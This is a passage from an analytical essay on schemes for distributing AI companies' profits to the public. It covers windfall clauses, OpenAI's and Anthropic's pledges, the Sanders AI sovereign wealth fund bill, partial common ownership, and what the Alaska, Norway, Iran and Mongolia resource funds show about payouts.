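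Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign a windfall clause when the race is more dangerous, such as when there are more competitors or they are closer together. A leader so far ahead that it would be fully careful anyway only loses by signing. They also assume that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, so their model gives a company that thinks its AI is safe no reason to sign.

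To prevent some companies from bearing the cost alone, the clause would take effect only if every competitor signed. A single refusal, perhaps by a company in another country, would then block it.

### Escaping the promise

A signatory with trillions of dollars at stake would have good reason to try to avoid paying, perhaps by booking the profits in a subsidiary that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. This is simpler than taxing a multinational, because nobody has to decide which country the profits belong to. The company also could not legally pay the money out to shareholders first, because the law allows dividends only from what is left after a company's liabilities.

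A company might also try to avoid the clause by selling its AI to a company that has not signed one. Suppose the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, leaving the shareholders $1 trillion. The sale price counts as profit, so selling for $2 trillion would leave them only about $670 billion. This argument holds for software and data centres, but not if the most valuable asset is the staff, who can resign and start a new company that has signed nothing.

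Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because spending on research and rented computers reduces profit, and an AI company can plausibly spend almost everything it earns on the next model. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The gradual brackets remove any reason to waste money to stay under a threshold, because even in the 20% bracket the company keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar before tax. But they don't cover a company that grows for decades while showing little profit, which a clause based on market value would.

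Signing is also voluntary. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company with a windfall would probably face heavy taxes or even nationalisation, so it could not realistically expect to keep everything without the clause. A company that signed would also gain goodwill years before it had to pay. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. These advantages are plausible, but no large AI company has publicly signed a windfall clause in the six years since the proposal. Voluntary payments are also the weak point of the Cali Fund, which asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute.

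Finally, a company could sign a windfall clause and later break it. Bova and colleagues found that in most cases companies would not want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead in the race, although the leader would prefer a weaker clause. The temptation is greatest after the race, however. In the example above, a leader that has won safely can raise its payoff from 0.82 to 1 by keeping the whole prize. Only a court could then make it pay, and according to Bova and colleagues, O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

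Even when a company wants to pay, the money may not reach the people with the best claim to it. In 1946 the Belgian mining company Union Minière, which had made a fortune from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

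### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI came closest to adopting a windfall clause. In 2019 it moved from a non-profit to what it called a capped-profit company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any further profit would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its cap on investor returns with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. The foundation will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It said it would spend $25 billion on health and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

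Removing the profit cap partly benefited OpenAI's foundation, which now has a share in all profits. Under the cap, it would have received nothing until investors had collected their full returns. But if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, most of the extra money would now go to investors instead of the foundation. OpenAI removed the cap before it had led to any payout. Promises about extreme profits are easiest to change while those profits are still hypothetical, although the attorneys general of Delaware and California did review this change because it involved a charity's assets.

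If the foundation spent 4% of a $130 billion stake each year, that would come to $5.2 billion, or about 63 cents for each person in the world. It has promised to fund programmes rather than pay people.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline. Possible uses include large donations to non-profits and "direct distributions to specific populations", such as workers harmed by AI. None of the shares may be used for lobbying or political donations.

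Anthropic announced the pledge as it prepared for a record share sale amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The timing fits O'Keefe and colleagues' prediction that companies would make pledges to reduce political risk.

The 5% is part of the roughly 20% of its shares that Anthropic estimates will go to the public good, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The rest comes from the co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, and from a programme that matches employees' donations of shares. Those donors choose their own causes, so the fund is the only part that the company could turn into a dividend.

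EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), published on the day Anthropic filed its registration statement, reported that the plan still needed stockholders' approval and that its recipients and governance were undecided. The co-founders should have little trouble winning an ordinary vote now that the company is listed, because their jointly held share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The board, however, would decide on the extra 2% steps, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of its seven directors.

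Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to Zinner. The company has roughly 18 billion shares, so it was worth about $1.6 trillion and the 5% was worth about $80 billion. If the fund spent 4% of that each year, a common rule for making an endowment last, it would have $3.2 billion a year, or 39 cents per person worldwide. At $120 a share, about the price in early December, it would have 52 cents per person. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money.

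The later steps could matter more, depending on how the company counts them. Suppose its value rises to ten times the baseline. If each step is a 50% rise over the previous one, there are five steps and the fund could own 15% of the company. If each step is a rise of half the original baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund could own 41%. In either case, the board could also choose to add nothing.

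A shareholding would yield much more than the windfall clause unless company profits became extremely large. Ignoring tax, an owner of 5% of a company has a claim on 5% of its profits from the first dollar. Under the illustrative brackets, the clause would take less than 5% of profits until they reached about 1.3% of gross world product, or $1.5 trillion a year. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake would be worth more than the clause until profits passed 13% of gross world product, a level no company has come near.

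A windfall clause has the advantage of being a contract with an outside party. Anthropic's fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so committing shares to it does not by itself put them out of Anthropic's control. Anthropic says it chose this form instead of a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. This form also means that the fund need not follow the rules for American charities, and that no attorney general automatically has the power to protect its assets, as two did with OpenAI's. Outsiders could enforce the pledge only if Anthropic signed a document that gave them the right. A proposed global wealth fund would avoid this problem by putting the shares in public hands.

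## Public shareholdings in AI companies

Anthropic would keep control of the shares it has pledged. Other proposals would give shares in AI companies to a government or a public fund, so that people own part of the industry whether or not its managers choose to share the gains.

### How a share differs from a tax

A profits tax takes a percentage of the profit a company reports each year, while a share is a claim on the company's profits for as long as it exists. Suppose an AI company spends all of its $100 billion in sales on chips and research and reports no profit. A 21% profits tax would raise nothing. Investors who expect large profits later may still value the company at $1 trillion, in which case a public fund with 10% of the shares would hold a stake worth $100 billion. The company couldn't keep profits from the fund by booking them in a Bermudan subsidiary, because shareholders in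 the parent own part of the subsidiary too.

In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova counts this as an advantage of shareholdings over windfall clauses. A shareholding is also harder to undo than a tax. A legislature can cut a tax rate in any budget, but it can end a shareholding only by selling the shares or giving them back.

A government that owns shares in a company takes on more risk than one that taxes the company's profits, because share prices can halve in a year when profits hardly change. Shares also produce cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells. Ordinary shares carry votes, so a government that owns enough of a company can help run it.

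### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would set up a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a public body, and give it half the shares of every large AI company through a tax. A company counts as large if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and equipment in them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least $10^{25}$ calculations. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, and the tax would apply to the AI part.

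The companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so it would lose no cash, but its existing owners would then hold only half of it. The fund would receive half of each class of share, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would issue an equal number to the fund. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still count as American if its owners or managers stayed largely the same.

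Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The commissioners would also place directors on the companies' boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These directors could put those goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

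Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs. It could divide the money in any proportion among direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, or spend it all on one of them.

The bill has made no progress since its introduction. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it. In September he proposed a separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, which *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes as unlikely to pass.

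The idea of a public stake in AI companies has wider support. President Trump has talked of making the American public a partner in AI. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump supports a public stake but would rather give people assets at the outset, which he called "pre-distribution", than cash payments, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated giving the US government a 5% stake in each leading AI company, according to Moon (2026).

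### What it would pay, on each side of the border

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, puts the fund's value at $7 trillion and the first payment at more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The payment matches a 5 per cent payout of $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. Divided among everyone alive, the same $350 billion would come to about $42 each.

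| What the fund owns and pays out | Yearly total | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the companies, paying 5% of its value | $350 billion | $1,030 | $42 |
| The same, after share prices halve | $175 billion | $515 | $21 |
| Half of the companies, paying dividends worth 1.2% of its value | $84 billion | $247 | $10 |
| 5% of the same companies, paying 5% of its value | $35 billion | $103 | $4.20 |

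The third row may be closer to the truth than the first. The bill rules out payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, though he accepted that many AI companies make no profit. Because companies pay dividends on every share, they would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. That is about two-thirds more than the combined pre-tax earnings of Alphabet, Nvidia and Microsoft in their latest financial years. Large American companies have recently paid dividends of a little over 1% of their value, and technology companies often pay less.

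Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose money it had put in. But its half of the shares would also lose value, and the payments would shrink accordingly.

Sending a tenth of the $350 billion abroad would cut each American's payment to about $926 and give everyone else about $4.40. Giving everyone in the world the full $1,030 would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than the whole fund is worth.

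The bill does not explain why the payments should go only to "the American people". Its findings state that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that the wealth it generates must benefit humanity. Sanders's account of who built AI, as Fortune (2026) reported it, includes every tweet, email and article, which would include those written in Jakarta or Lima. The practical reason for the limit is that Congress has legal power over the companies and answers to American voters. However, foreign investors, including Norway's state oil fund, own large numbers of American technology shares, so Norwegians would help pay for a dividend that they could not receive.

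### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents a public wealth fund as one of several early ideas for discussion. Gardels quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth. It could invest in AI companies and the wider range of firms that adopt their products, and pay its returns directly to citizens. Spreading its money this widely would make it less exposed to a crash in AI shares than Sanders's fund, but would also give it less influence over any one company.

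OpenAI leaves open where the money would come from, suggesting that governments and AI companies work it out together. Altman has elsewhere proposed, as Gardels describes, that companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value every year. For the companies behind Sanders's estimate, worth $14 trillion, that would be $350 billion of shares in the first year. If the companies issued new shares each time and the fund sold none, the fund would own about 22% of them after ten years and half after about 27. Altman's plan would therefore take longer than Sanders's to reach 50%, but the fund's stake would continue to grow after that.

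The word "citizen" excludes foreigners abroad and possibly those living in the United States. OpenAI gives no argument for this beyond offering its ideas as a contribution to democratic debate, which takes place within countries. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1 billion, so even if every American used ChatGPT, about two-thirds of its users would live elsewhere.

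### A British dividend fund

Britain has no company of OpenAI's size to take shares in. An article in the New Statesman argues that this shuts the country out of the ownership debate altogether. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, thinks Britain has other things to bargain with. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help a private company make money. A developer waiting until 2033 for an electricity connection might give up some equity to get one sooner.

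Byrne's proposal would expand the UK government's Sovereign AI fund, which started with £500 million, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs 'British winners'*. That is £7.25 each for about 69 million people. A 5% payout would give each person 36 pence a year, or £3.60 if the investments grew tenfold. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) found through freedom of information requests that more than a third of the companies the fund has backed are American-owned, so some of the gains would leave the country.

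In Britain, LabourList (2026) published a plan for a National Data Wealth Fund, which would license public datasets instead of selling them, in return for royalties, equity or a share of revenue. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* suggests a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would pay every citizen an equal dividend. The fund would receive equity from companies using national computing facilities, or from the largest AI developers as a condition of operating in Britain.

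These plans also leave out everyone abroad, but they have a better reason than the American plans do. Byrne (2026), *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, bases its case mainly on what Britain itself supplies, listing grid connections, planning permission, research money, government contracts and workers willing to adopt the technology. People in Peru, for example, contribute to none of these. The same reasoning would give Britons a dividend for hosting data centres but nothing for the books and forum posts that American companies have already used to train their models.

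### The Windfall Trust's global fund

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, sketches a fund that would hold AI wealth on behalf of humanity and make regular payments to individuals everywhere. She argues that humanity has a claim to this wealth because the models depend on shared infrastructure, public data and accumulated knowledge, and because job losses would cross borders. She would start payments in the poorest communities, because a small sum helps most there, and extend them as the fund grew. Everyone would eventually be included, but most people whose data trained the models would wait, perhaps for decades.

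The arithmetic supports her. The $350 billion that would give everyone $42 would instead give about $440 each to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, which is at least two-fifths of their annual income. Paying every person a dollar a day would take a fund of about $61 trillion with a 5% annual payout, more than four times the value of all the companies in Sanders's estimate.

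The sketch includes no way to get the shares. No world body can demand them, and Yelizarova accepts that a fund would have to act before it was clear whether the value would go to AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers or the firms that automate their offices. She suggests that the public could grant AI companies the broad copyright exemptions they want in exchange for a stake. Countries without AI companies could in principle make the same trade, since they have copyright laws too, but a developer that already has the text may see little need to bargain. The Windfall Trust is now setting up working groups on these questions in several countries, partly with a grant from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answers.

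### Shares that people can sell

A government that acquired half of the AI industry could give the shares directly to people. Each American would get about $20,600 worth of Sanders's fund, which many people might prefer to $1,030 a year. If the shares were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get about $840 worth.

RadicalxChange opposes this because of what happened in Russia in the 1990s. From October 1992 the government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that could be exchanged for shares in state companies or sold. Many people needed cash and had never owned a share, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova says Czechoslovakia's scheme had better results because of a public information campaign and a steadier economy. The Czechoslovak scheme came first, with bidding for shares under way by May 1992, though she dates it a year after the Russian one.

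The Czech record is also more mixed than she suggests. Citizens paid about 1,000 crowns for a book of points they could use to bid for shares. They could not sell the points but could hand them to investment funds, which collected roughly 70% of the points in the first round. Some fund managers then stripped assets from the companies they controlled, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. So banning the sale of points did not keep ordinary people in charge of their shares.

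State ownership did not protect the Russians either. Many of the biggest oligarch fortunes came from auctions in 1995, in which the government pledged its remaining stakes in oil and metals companies to favoured banks as security for loans, at very low prices. RadicalxChange treats Russia as a reason to hold the public's shares collectively, but the safety of a collective holding still depends on the government that manages it.

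Most of the Russian problem would not arise for Americans given listed shares today. Nvidia shares have a public price, so sellers would get what their shares are worth and lose only the future income. A worldwide handout would look more like Russia, because someone with no brokerage account and a sick child would sell an $840 claim for whatever cash a local buyer offered. A right to payments that nobody can sell or pledge would avoid this, but a family could not get its full value at once in an emergency.

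### A price the owner has to set

Partial common ownership avoids handing over shares at all. In RadicalxChange's version for AI:

1. A lab declares a price for any model it runs above a certain level of ability.
2. It pays a yearly fee to a public fund, as a percentage of that price.
3. Anyone entitled to do so can take the model by paying the declared price, and the lab cannot refuse.

Suppose a model is worth $100 billion to its developer, and the annual fee is 5% of the price the developer declares. Declaring the true value would cost $5 billion a year. Declaring $60 billion would save $2 billion in fees, but the developer would lose $40 billion if someone bought the model at that price. Understating the value is therefore profitable only if the chance of a sale in a given year is below 5%. In general, understating the value by $x$ saves $rx$ at a fee rate of $r$ and loses $x$ with probability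 $p$, so it is profitable when $p < r$. Overstating is profitable when the chance of a sale at the higher price exceeds $r$. The developer does best to declare the true value when the fee rate roughly matches the chance that someone would buy at that value. The $5 billion would come to about $15 a year for each American, or 60 cents for each person on Earth.

Only the government needs the right to buy the model at the price its lab declares. Taiwan ran such a scheme for land from 1954 to 1977, with the state as the sole buyer, and RadicalxChange argues that one buyer with enough money and clear rules can keep declared prices accurate. The government would then need $100 billion available, and a lab that doubted it would ever spend the money could safely declare too low a price.

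RadicalxChange recognises a more basic weakness. The highest bidder for a piece of land usually has the most productive use for it, but the highest bidder for a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, expects to extract the most revenue from it. That may be just what the public wants to prevent. RadicalxChange would therefore put the model in a public trust and auction only a licence to run it, on the same terms, among operators that had passed safety checks. The result depends almost entirely on the safety checks, which the auction does nothing to improve.

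The scheme also suits models less well than land. A leading model may be out of date within months, while land keeps its value. And a developer that gives up a model still employs the people who built it, who can build another.

### Objections to a government stake

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the American government cannot neutrally regulate companies it partly owns, since it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and may prosecute them (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). The Trump administration has already taken stakes in Intel, US Steel and several mining companies without a formal fund to hold them.

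The Sanders bill tries to limit political influence. The president could remove commissioners only for cause, no more than four of the seven could belong to one party, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. But four is a majority, and when one party holds the White House and both chambers of Congress, its leaders would draw up every list of candidates, though for five of the seats they would have to consult the senior member of the other party on a committee. A fund with non-voting shares would better address DeHaven's objection, but it would defeat Sanders's main purpose of letting the public block uses of AI that it thinks harmful.

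DeHaven adds that Norway and Alaska put money into their funds from resources the state already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take private property. Sanders answers that AI is a public resource because it is made from everyone's knowledge. That is a serious reply, but it makes it harder to justify limiting the fund to Americans. If American books and websites are part of a common inheritance, so are everyone else's, and the US Treasury has no obvious right to the whole of a claim that comes from all of humanity.

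The bill would also make some investments unattractive. Suppose a company that has already paid the tax sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre worth exactly that. The company's value rises by $10 billion and the fund still owns half, so the fund gains $5 billion without investing anything. The new investors hold shares worth the $10 billion they paid. The fund's gain therefore comes from the earlier private owners, who benefit from the project only if the data centre is worth more than $20 billion. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or using their profits, which is easy for Alphabet but hard for an unprofitable young company. Start-up owners would also lose half their company once its sales passed $200 million. Exempting shares sold for cash would fix the first problem, and rates that rose gradually with size would reduce the second, though the public would end up with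 less.

Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* warns that a public that profits from AI may no longer want to restrain it, and notes that Norway still issues licences to drill for oil in the Arctic. It suggests that Altman may see 5% as a cheap way to buy a ban on Chinese competitors or protection from regulation. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, it would cost each American about $103 a year under the Sanders bill and about $10 under Altman's 5% stake. Altman's proposal would therefore give voters less reason to oppose regulating the companies, but it would also give them very little power over them.

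A government that taxes profits already has some of this conflict of interest, because its revenue also falls when companies earn less. Few people think a 21% profits tax stops a government from regulating companies properly. A shareholding makes the loss more visible, though, especially if people receive smaller payments and are told why. Spreading the fund across the whole stock market, as OpenAI suggests, would weaken the link between the payments and AI companies' profits. Spending the money on general services would also weaken it, but would remove the direct payment that makes the idea popular. People in other countries would receive no dividend and have no vote on the commission, but they would still use models whose main regulator earned more when the companies did.

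## What national resource funds show

The Alaska and Norway funds, which DeHaven contrasted with the Sanders plan, were funded by oil that belonged to the public before anyone drilled for it. Other governments have paid people from gas, mining, fuel prices and a casino. Some of these payments have lasted for decades, while others lost much of their value within a few years. The table compares six schemes.

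| Scheme | Where the money comes from | What it pays | Who benefits | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, since 1982 | Returns on invested oil royalties | A yearly dividend, by formula until 2015 and by vote since | Residents of at least a year | The dividend competes with public services |
| Norway, since 1996 | Returns on invested oil and gas revenue | No dividend; about 3% of the fund goes to the budget each year | Users of public services | None serious so far |
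| Iran, from 2010 | Higher fuel and energy prices at home | A fixed monthly sum | Nearly everyone in the country | Inflation |
| Mongolia, 2010–12 | Mining income, received or expected | A fixed monthly sum | Every citizen | Spending ran ahead of income |
| Bolivia, since 2008 | Mainly a tax on gas and oil | A fixed monthly pension | People aged 60 and over | Falling gas output |
| Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, since the 1990s | Casino profits | Half the profits, in two payments a year | Enrolled members, wherever they live | New casinos nearby |

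### Alaska's locked savings and unlocked dividend

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for drilling rights, and legislators quickly spent it. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The amendment, reprinted in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026), puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the fund. The state may invest this principal but not spend it. Income from the investments goes to the state's general fund unless a law provides otherwise, so the legislature decides whether to pay a dividend to residents.

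Alaska's first dividend law, passed in 1980, gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959. The state defended this partly as a reward for past contributions, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this was not a legitimate purpose and struck the law down in 1982. Everyone who qualifies now gets the same amount. According to *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, by Jones and Marinescu (2022), applicants must have lived in Alaska for at least 12 months. Children and permanent residents without US citizenship qualify, but people in prison for a felony do not. About 600,000 of the state's 740,000 residents received a dividend in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

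Until 2015 the payment followed a formula in state law. The state added up the fund's realised income over five years, meaning interest, rent, dividends and profits from sales. It took 21% of the total and divided half of that among the eligible applicants:

$$\text{dividend} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.21 \times (Y_1 + Y_2 + Y_3 + Y_4 + Y_5)}{n}$$

Here $Y_1$ to $Y_5$ are the fund's income in each of the five years and $n$ is the number of applicants. If the fund earned $22 billion over five years and 630,000 people qualified, each would get about $3,670. Using five years of income reduced the effect of a bad year, but the dividend still ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

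The formula failed after the oil price collapsed in 2014. Alaska has no personal income tax and no state sales tax, so it had little other revenue to pay for schools and police. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut the payment to $1,022. Current and former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let lawmakers commit the fund's income to dividends without a yearly vote. But the Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled that any use of the income has to go through the ordinary budget, where the governor can veto it. The formula is still in state law, but it no longer determines the size of the dividend.

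In 2018 the legislature limited what the state can take from the fund each year, now to 5% of its average value over five financial years. For the year that began in July 2026, the average was $79.9 billion and the limit $4.0 billion. That money has to cover both services and dividends, and it makes up about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. The governor's budget put the full 2026 dividend under the old formula at about $3,650 a person, or $2.3 billion, more than half of the limit. The same conflict arose in 2019, when David Talerico, a Republican legislator, proposed exceeding the new limit to pay the traditional dividend, which he called an obligation to citizens (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). The House voted it down.

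| Year | Paid per person | Estimate under the old formula | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1,606 | $2,910 | 55% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | $3,800 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $3,650 | 33% |

The 2019 estimate comes from *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (Keithley, 2026), a column by an advocate of the full dividend. The latest payment, announced in September in the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), includes $200 of energy relief. Sabbatini reported in the Juneau Independent that unexpectedly high oil prices during the Iran war funded the relief. Without it, the payment would have matched 2025's, the lowest since the dividend began after adjusting for inflation.

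Cutting an equal dividend costs every recipient the same amount. In Alaska, a family of four got $4,000 in 2025 instead of about $15,200. The $11,200 difference is 28% of a $40,000 income and less than 3% of a $400,000 one. The state could have raised the money through an income tax that took far less from the poorer family, but legislators found it easier to reduce a payment than to introduce a tax.

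The savings have fared much better. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), the fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026. Royalties added only $535 million over the year, less than 0.6% of the fund's value, so the fund now depends mostly on worldwide investments and could outlast the oil. But about $18 billion is in an earnings account that legislators can spend by an ordinary vote. They did not make that year's transfer of about $1.5 billion from earnings to principal, which is meant to offset inflation. That money is still in the fund, but it lacks the constitutional protection that principal has.

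### Effects on work and poverty

Almost every Alaskan receives the dividend, so researchers can't compare recipients with similar neighbours who get nothing. Jones and Marinescu instead built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights so that the synthetic state's employment and population closely matched Alaska's from 1977 to 1981, before the first dividend, and then compared the two over the years to 2014.

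Alaska's employment rate averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than that of its synthetic counterpart. To see whether gaps of this size arise by chance, Jones and Marinescu ran the same comparison 1,836 times, covering every state and pretending that a dividend began in various years. About 94% of these runs produced a bigger gap. The share of Alaskans working part-time rose by 1.8 points, or 17%, and only 2% of the runs matched that. Most of the rise seems to have come from married women, whose part-time rate rose by 3.5 points.

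Studies of lottery winners suggest that payments of this size should lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients' spending created enough local jobs to make up for it. That is plausible, but their estimate ranges from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 3.3, so it is strong evidence against a mass departure from work but can't exclude the full 1.7-point fall. *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer, 2019) used year-to-year changes in the dividend and also found a small effect: an extra $1,000 a person shrank the labour market by 0.2% over a year.

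The effect on poverty was much larger. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, used census records from 1990 onwards, corrected for dividends families had not reported for their children. The dividend reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. These estimates count the dividend as income and largely ignore how people might have behaved without it. The effect has weakened since 2000 as inflation has reduced the dividend's value.

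Alaska's dividend lowered the Gini index of income inequality by only 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, because rich residents receive it too. But it gave ordinary households some income from capital. Keithley calculates that from 2010 to 2024, investments and property supplied 9.5% of income for the richest tenth of Alaskan households and 3.2% for everyone else. Including the dividend, the figures were 10.5% and 7.1%.

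These findings concern payments of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year to people in a rich country. The largest worldwide dividend considered so far, from half of the American AI industry, would pay each person $42. That is too little to discourage an Alaskan from working or to lift one out of poverty. For someone living on $3 a day, it would be about 4% of a year's income. Trials of cash transfers run by charities in poor countries are a better guide to its effects on people at that income.

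### Norway's fund without a dividend

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, is worth roughly $2 trillion, more than 20 times as much as Alaska's. That is over $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents, but the fund makes no direct payments to them.

Norway's government taxes oil company profits at 78% and owns large shares of the oil and gas fields. Its net income from petroleum goes into the fund, which invests only abroad. This spreads risk beyond the national economy and keeps oil money from pushing up wages and prices in a small country, which would make other exporters less competitive. Each year parliament moves some of the fund into the ordinary budget. A 2001 guideline limited these transfers to the fund's expected return after inflation, which was 4%, and the government lowered the figure to 3% in 2017. The limit applies on average, so transfers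 can rise above it in a recession and fall below it in a boom.

Spending 3% of Norway's $2 trillion fund provides about $60 billion a year, or $10,700 per resident, for things like hospitals, universities and pensions. That is nearly nine times what an Alaskan received in 2026, although Alaska's fund pays for services too. A person with cancer may get far more than $10,700 in a year, and a healthy 30-year-old far less. Services can therefore share wealth according to need, which an equal dividend can't do, and insure people against costs too large for a yearly payment to cover.

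Norway's 3% guideline is a political agreement with less legal force than Alaska's old formula, yet governments of different parties have largely kept to it. One likely reason is that Norway never made the fund its main source of revenue. It collects income tax and a 25% VAT, so a fall in the oil price doesn't force it to choose between protecting the fund and paying for schools. A national AI dividend would probably face Alaska's problem, at least in the United States, where the federal government already borrows well over a trillion dollars a year and would have many other uses for the money.

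Sharing through public services requires a government that provides them. Norwegians can use hospitals that their fund helps pay for, but no single hospital system covers the Peruvian, Nigerian and Indonesian writers whose text trained a chatbot. An international fund could support vaccination or schools in their countries, and small sums might do more good spent this way than as cash, but many contributors would get no benefit they could identify.

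### Iran, Mongolia and Bolivia

In December 2010 Iran sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which the state had kept very low. The price of rationed petrol went up fourfold. To compensate, the government paid 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, for every person whose household signed up. More than 90% of the population signed up. Officials had intended to leave out richer families, but dropped the plan after the public objected to being sorted by income. According to Berman (2018), the payments were worth 29% of the median family's income.

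Richer families own more cars and had gained more from cheap petrol, so the reform at first moved a lot of money to poorer people. Raghavan and Schneier's fee on generated words would likewise move money from heavy users to light ones. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei later found no sign that Iranians as a whole worked less because of the payments.

Inflation then reduced the value of the payments, because the government had fixed them in rials. The higher energy prices made other goods more expensive, international sanctions weakened the currency, and the state had to borrow because the payments cost more than the reform raised. Prices roughly doubled in three years, which halved what the payment could buy. In general, a fixed payment keeps a fraction $1/(1+i)^t$ of its value after $t$ years of inflation at rate $i$. At 30% inflation, it keeps 27% after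 five years.

Alaska's old formula gave some protection from inflation, since rents, share prices and company profits tend to rise with other prices. A worldwide dividend paid in dollars by an AI fund would also have protected Iranians against the fall of the rial, if banks could have delivered it despite the sanctions.

Mongolia promised its payments before it had the money. Before the 2008 election, one of the two main parties offered every citizen 1 million tugrik from mining, about $850, and the other then offered 1.5 million. The two parties went on to govern together. Economists planning the resulting Human Development Fund studied the Alaskan and Norwegian funds, according to Brookings, but the government did not build up savings first, as those funds had. From 2010 to 2012 the fund paid every citizen 21,000 tugrik a month, about $16, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's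 *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*.

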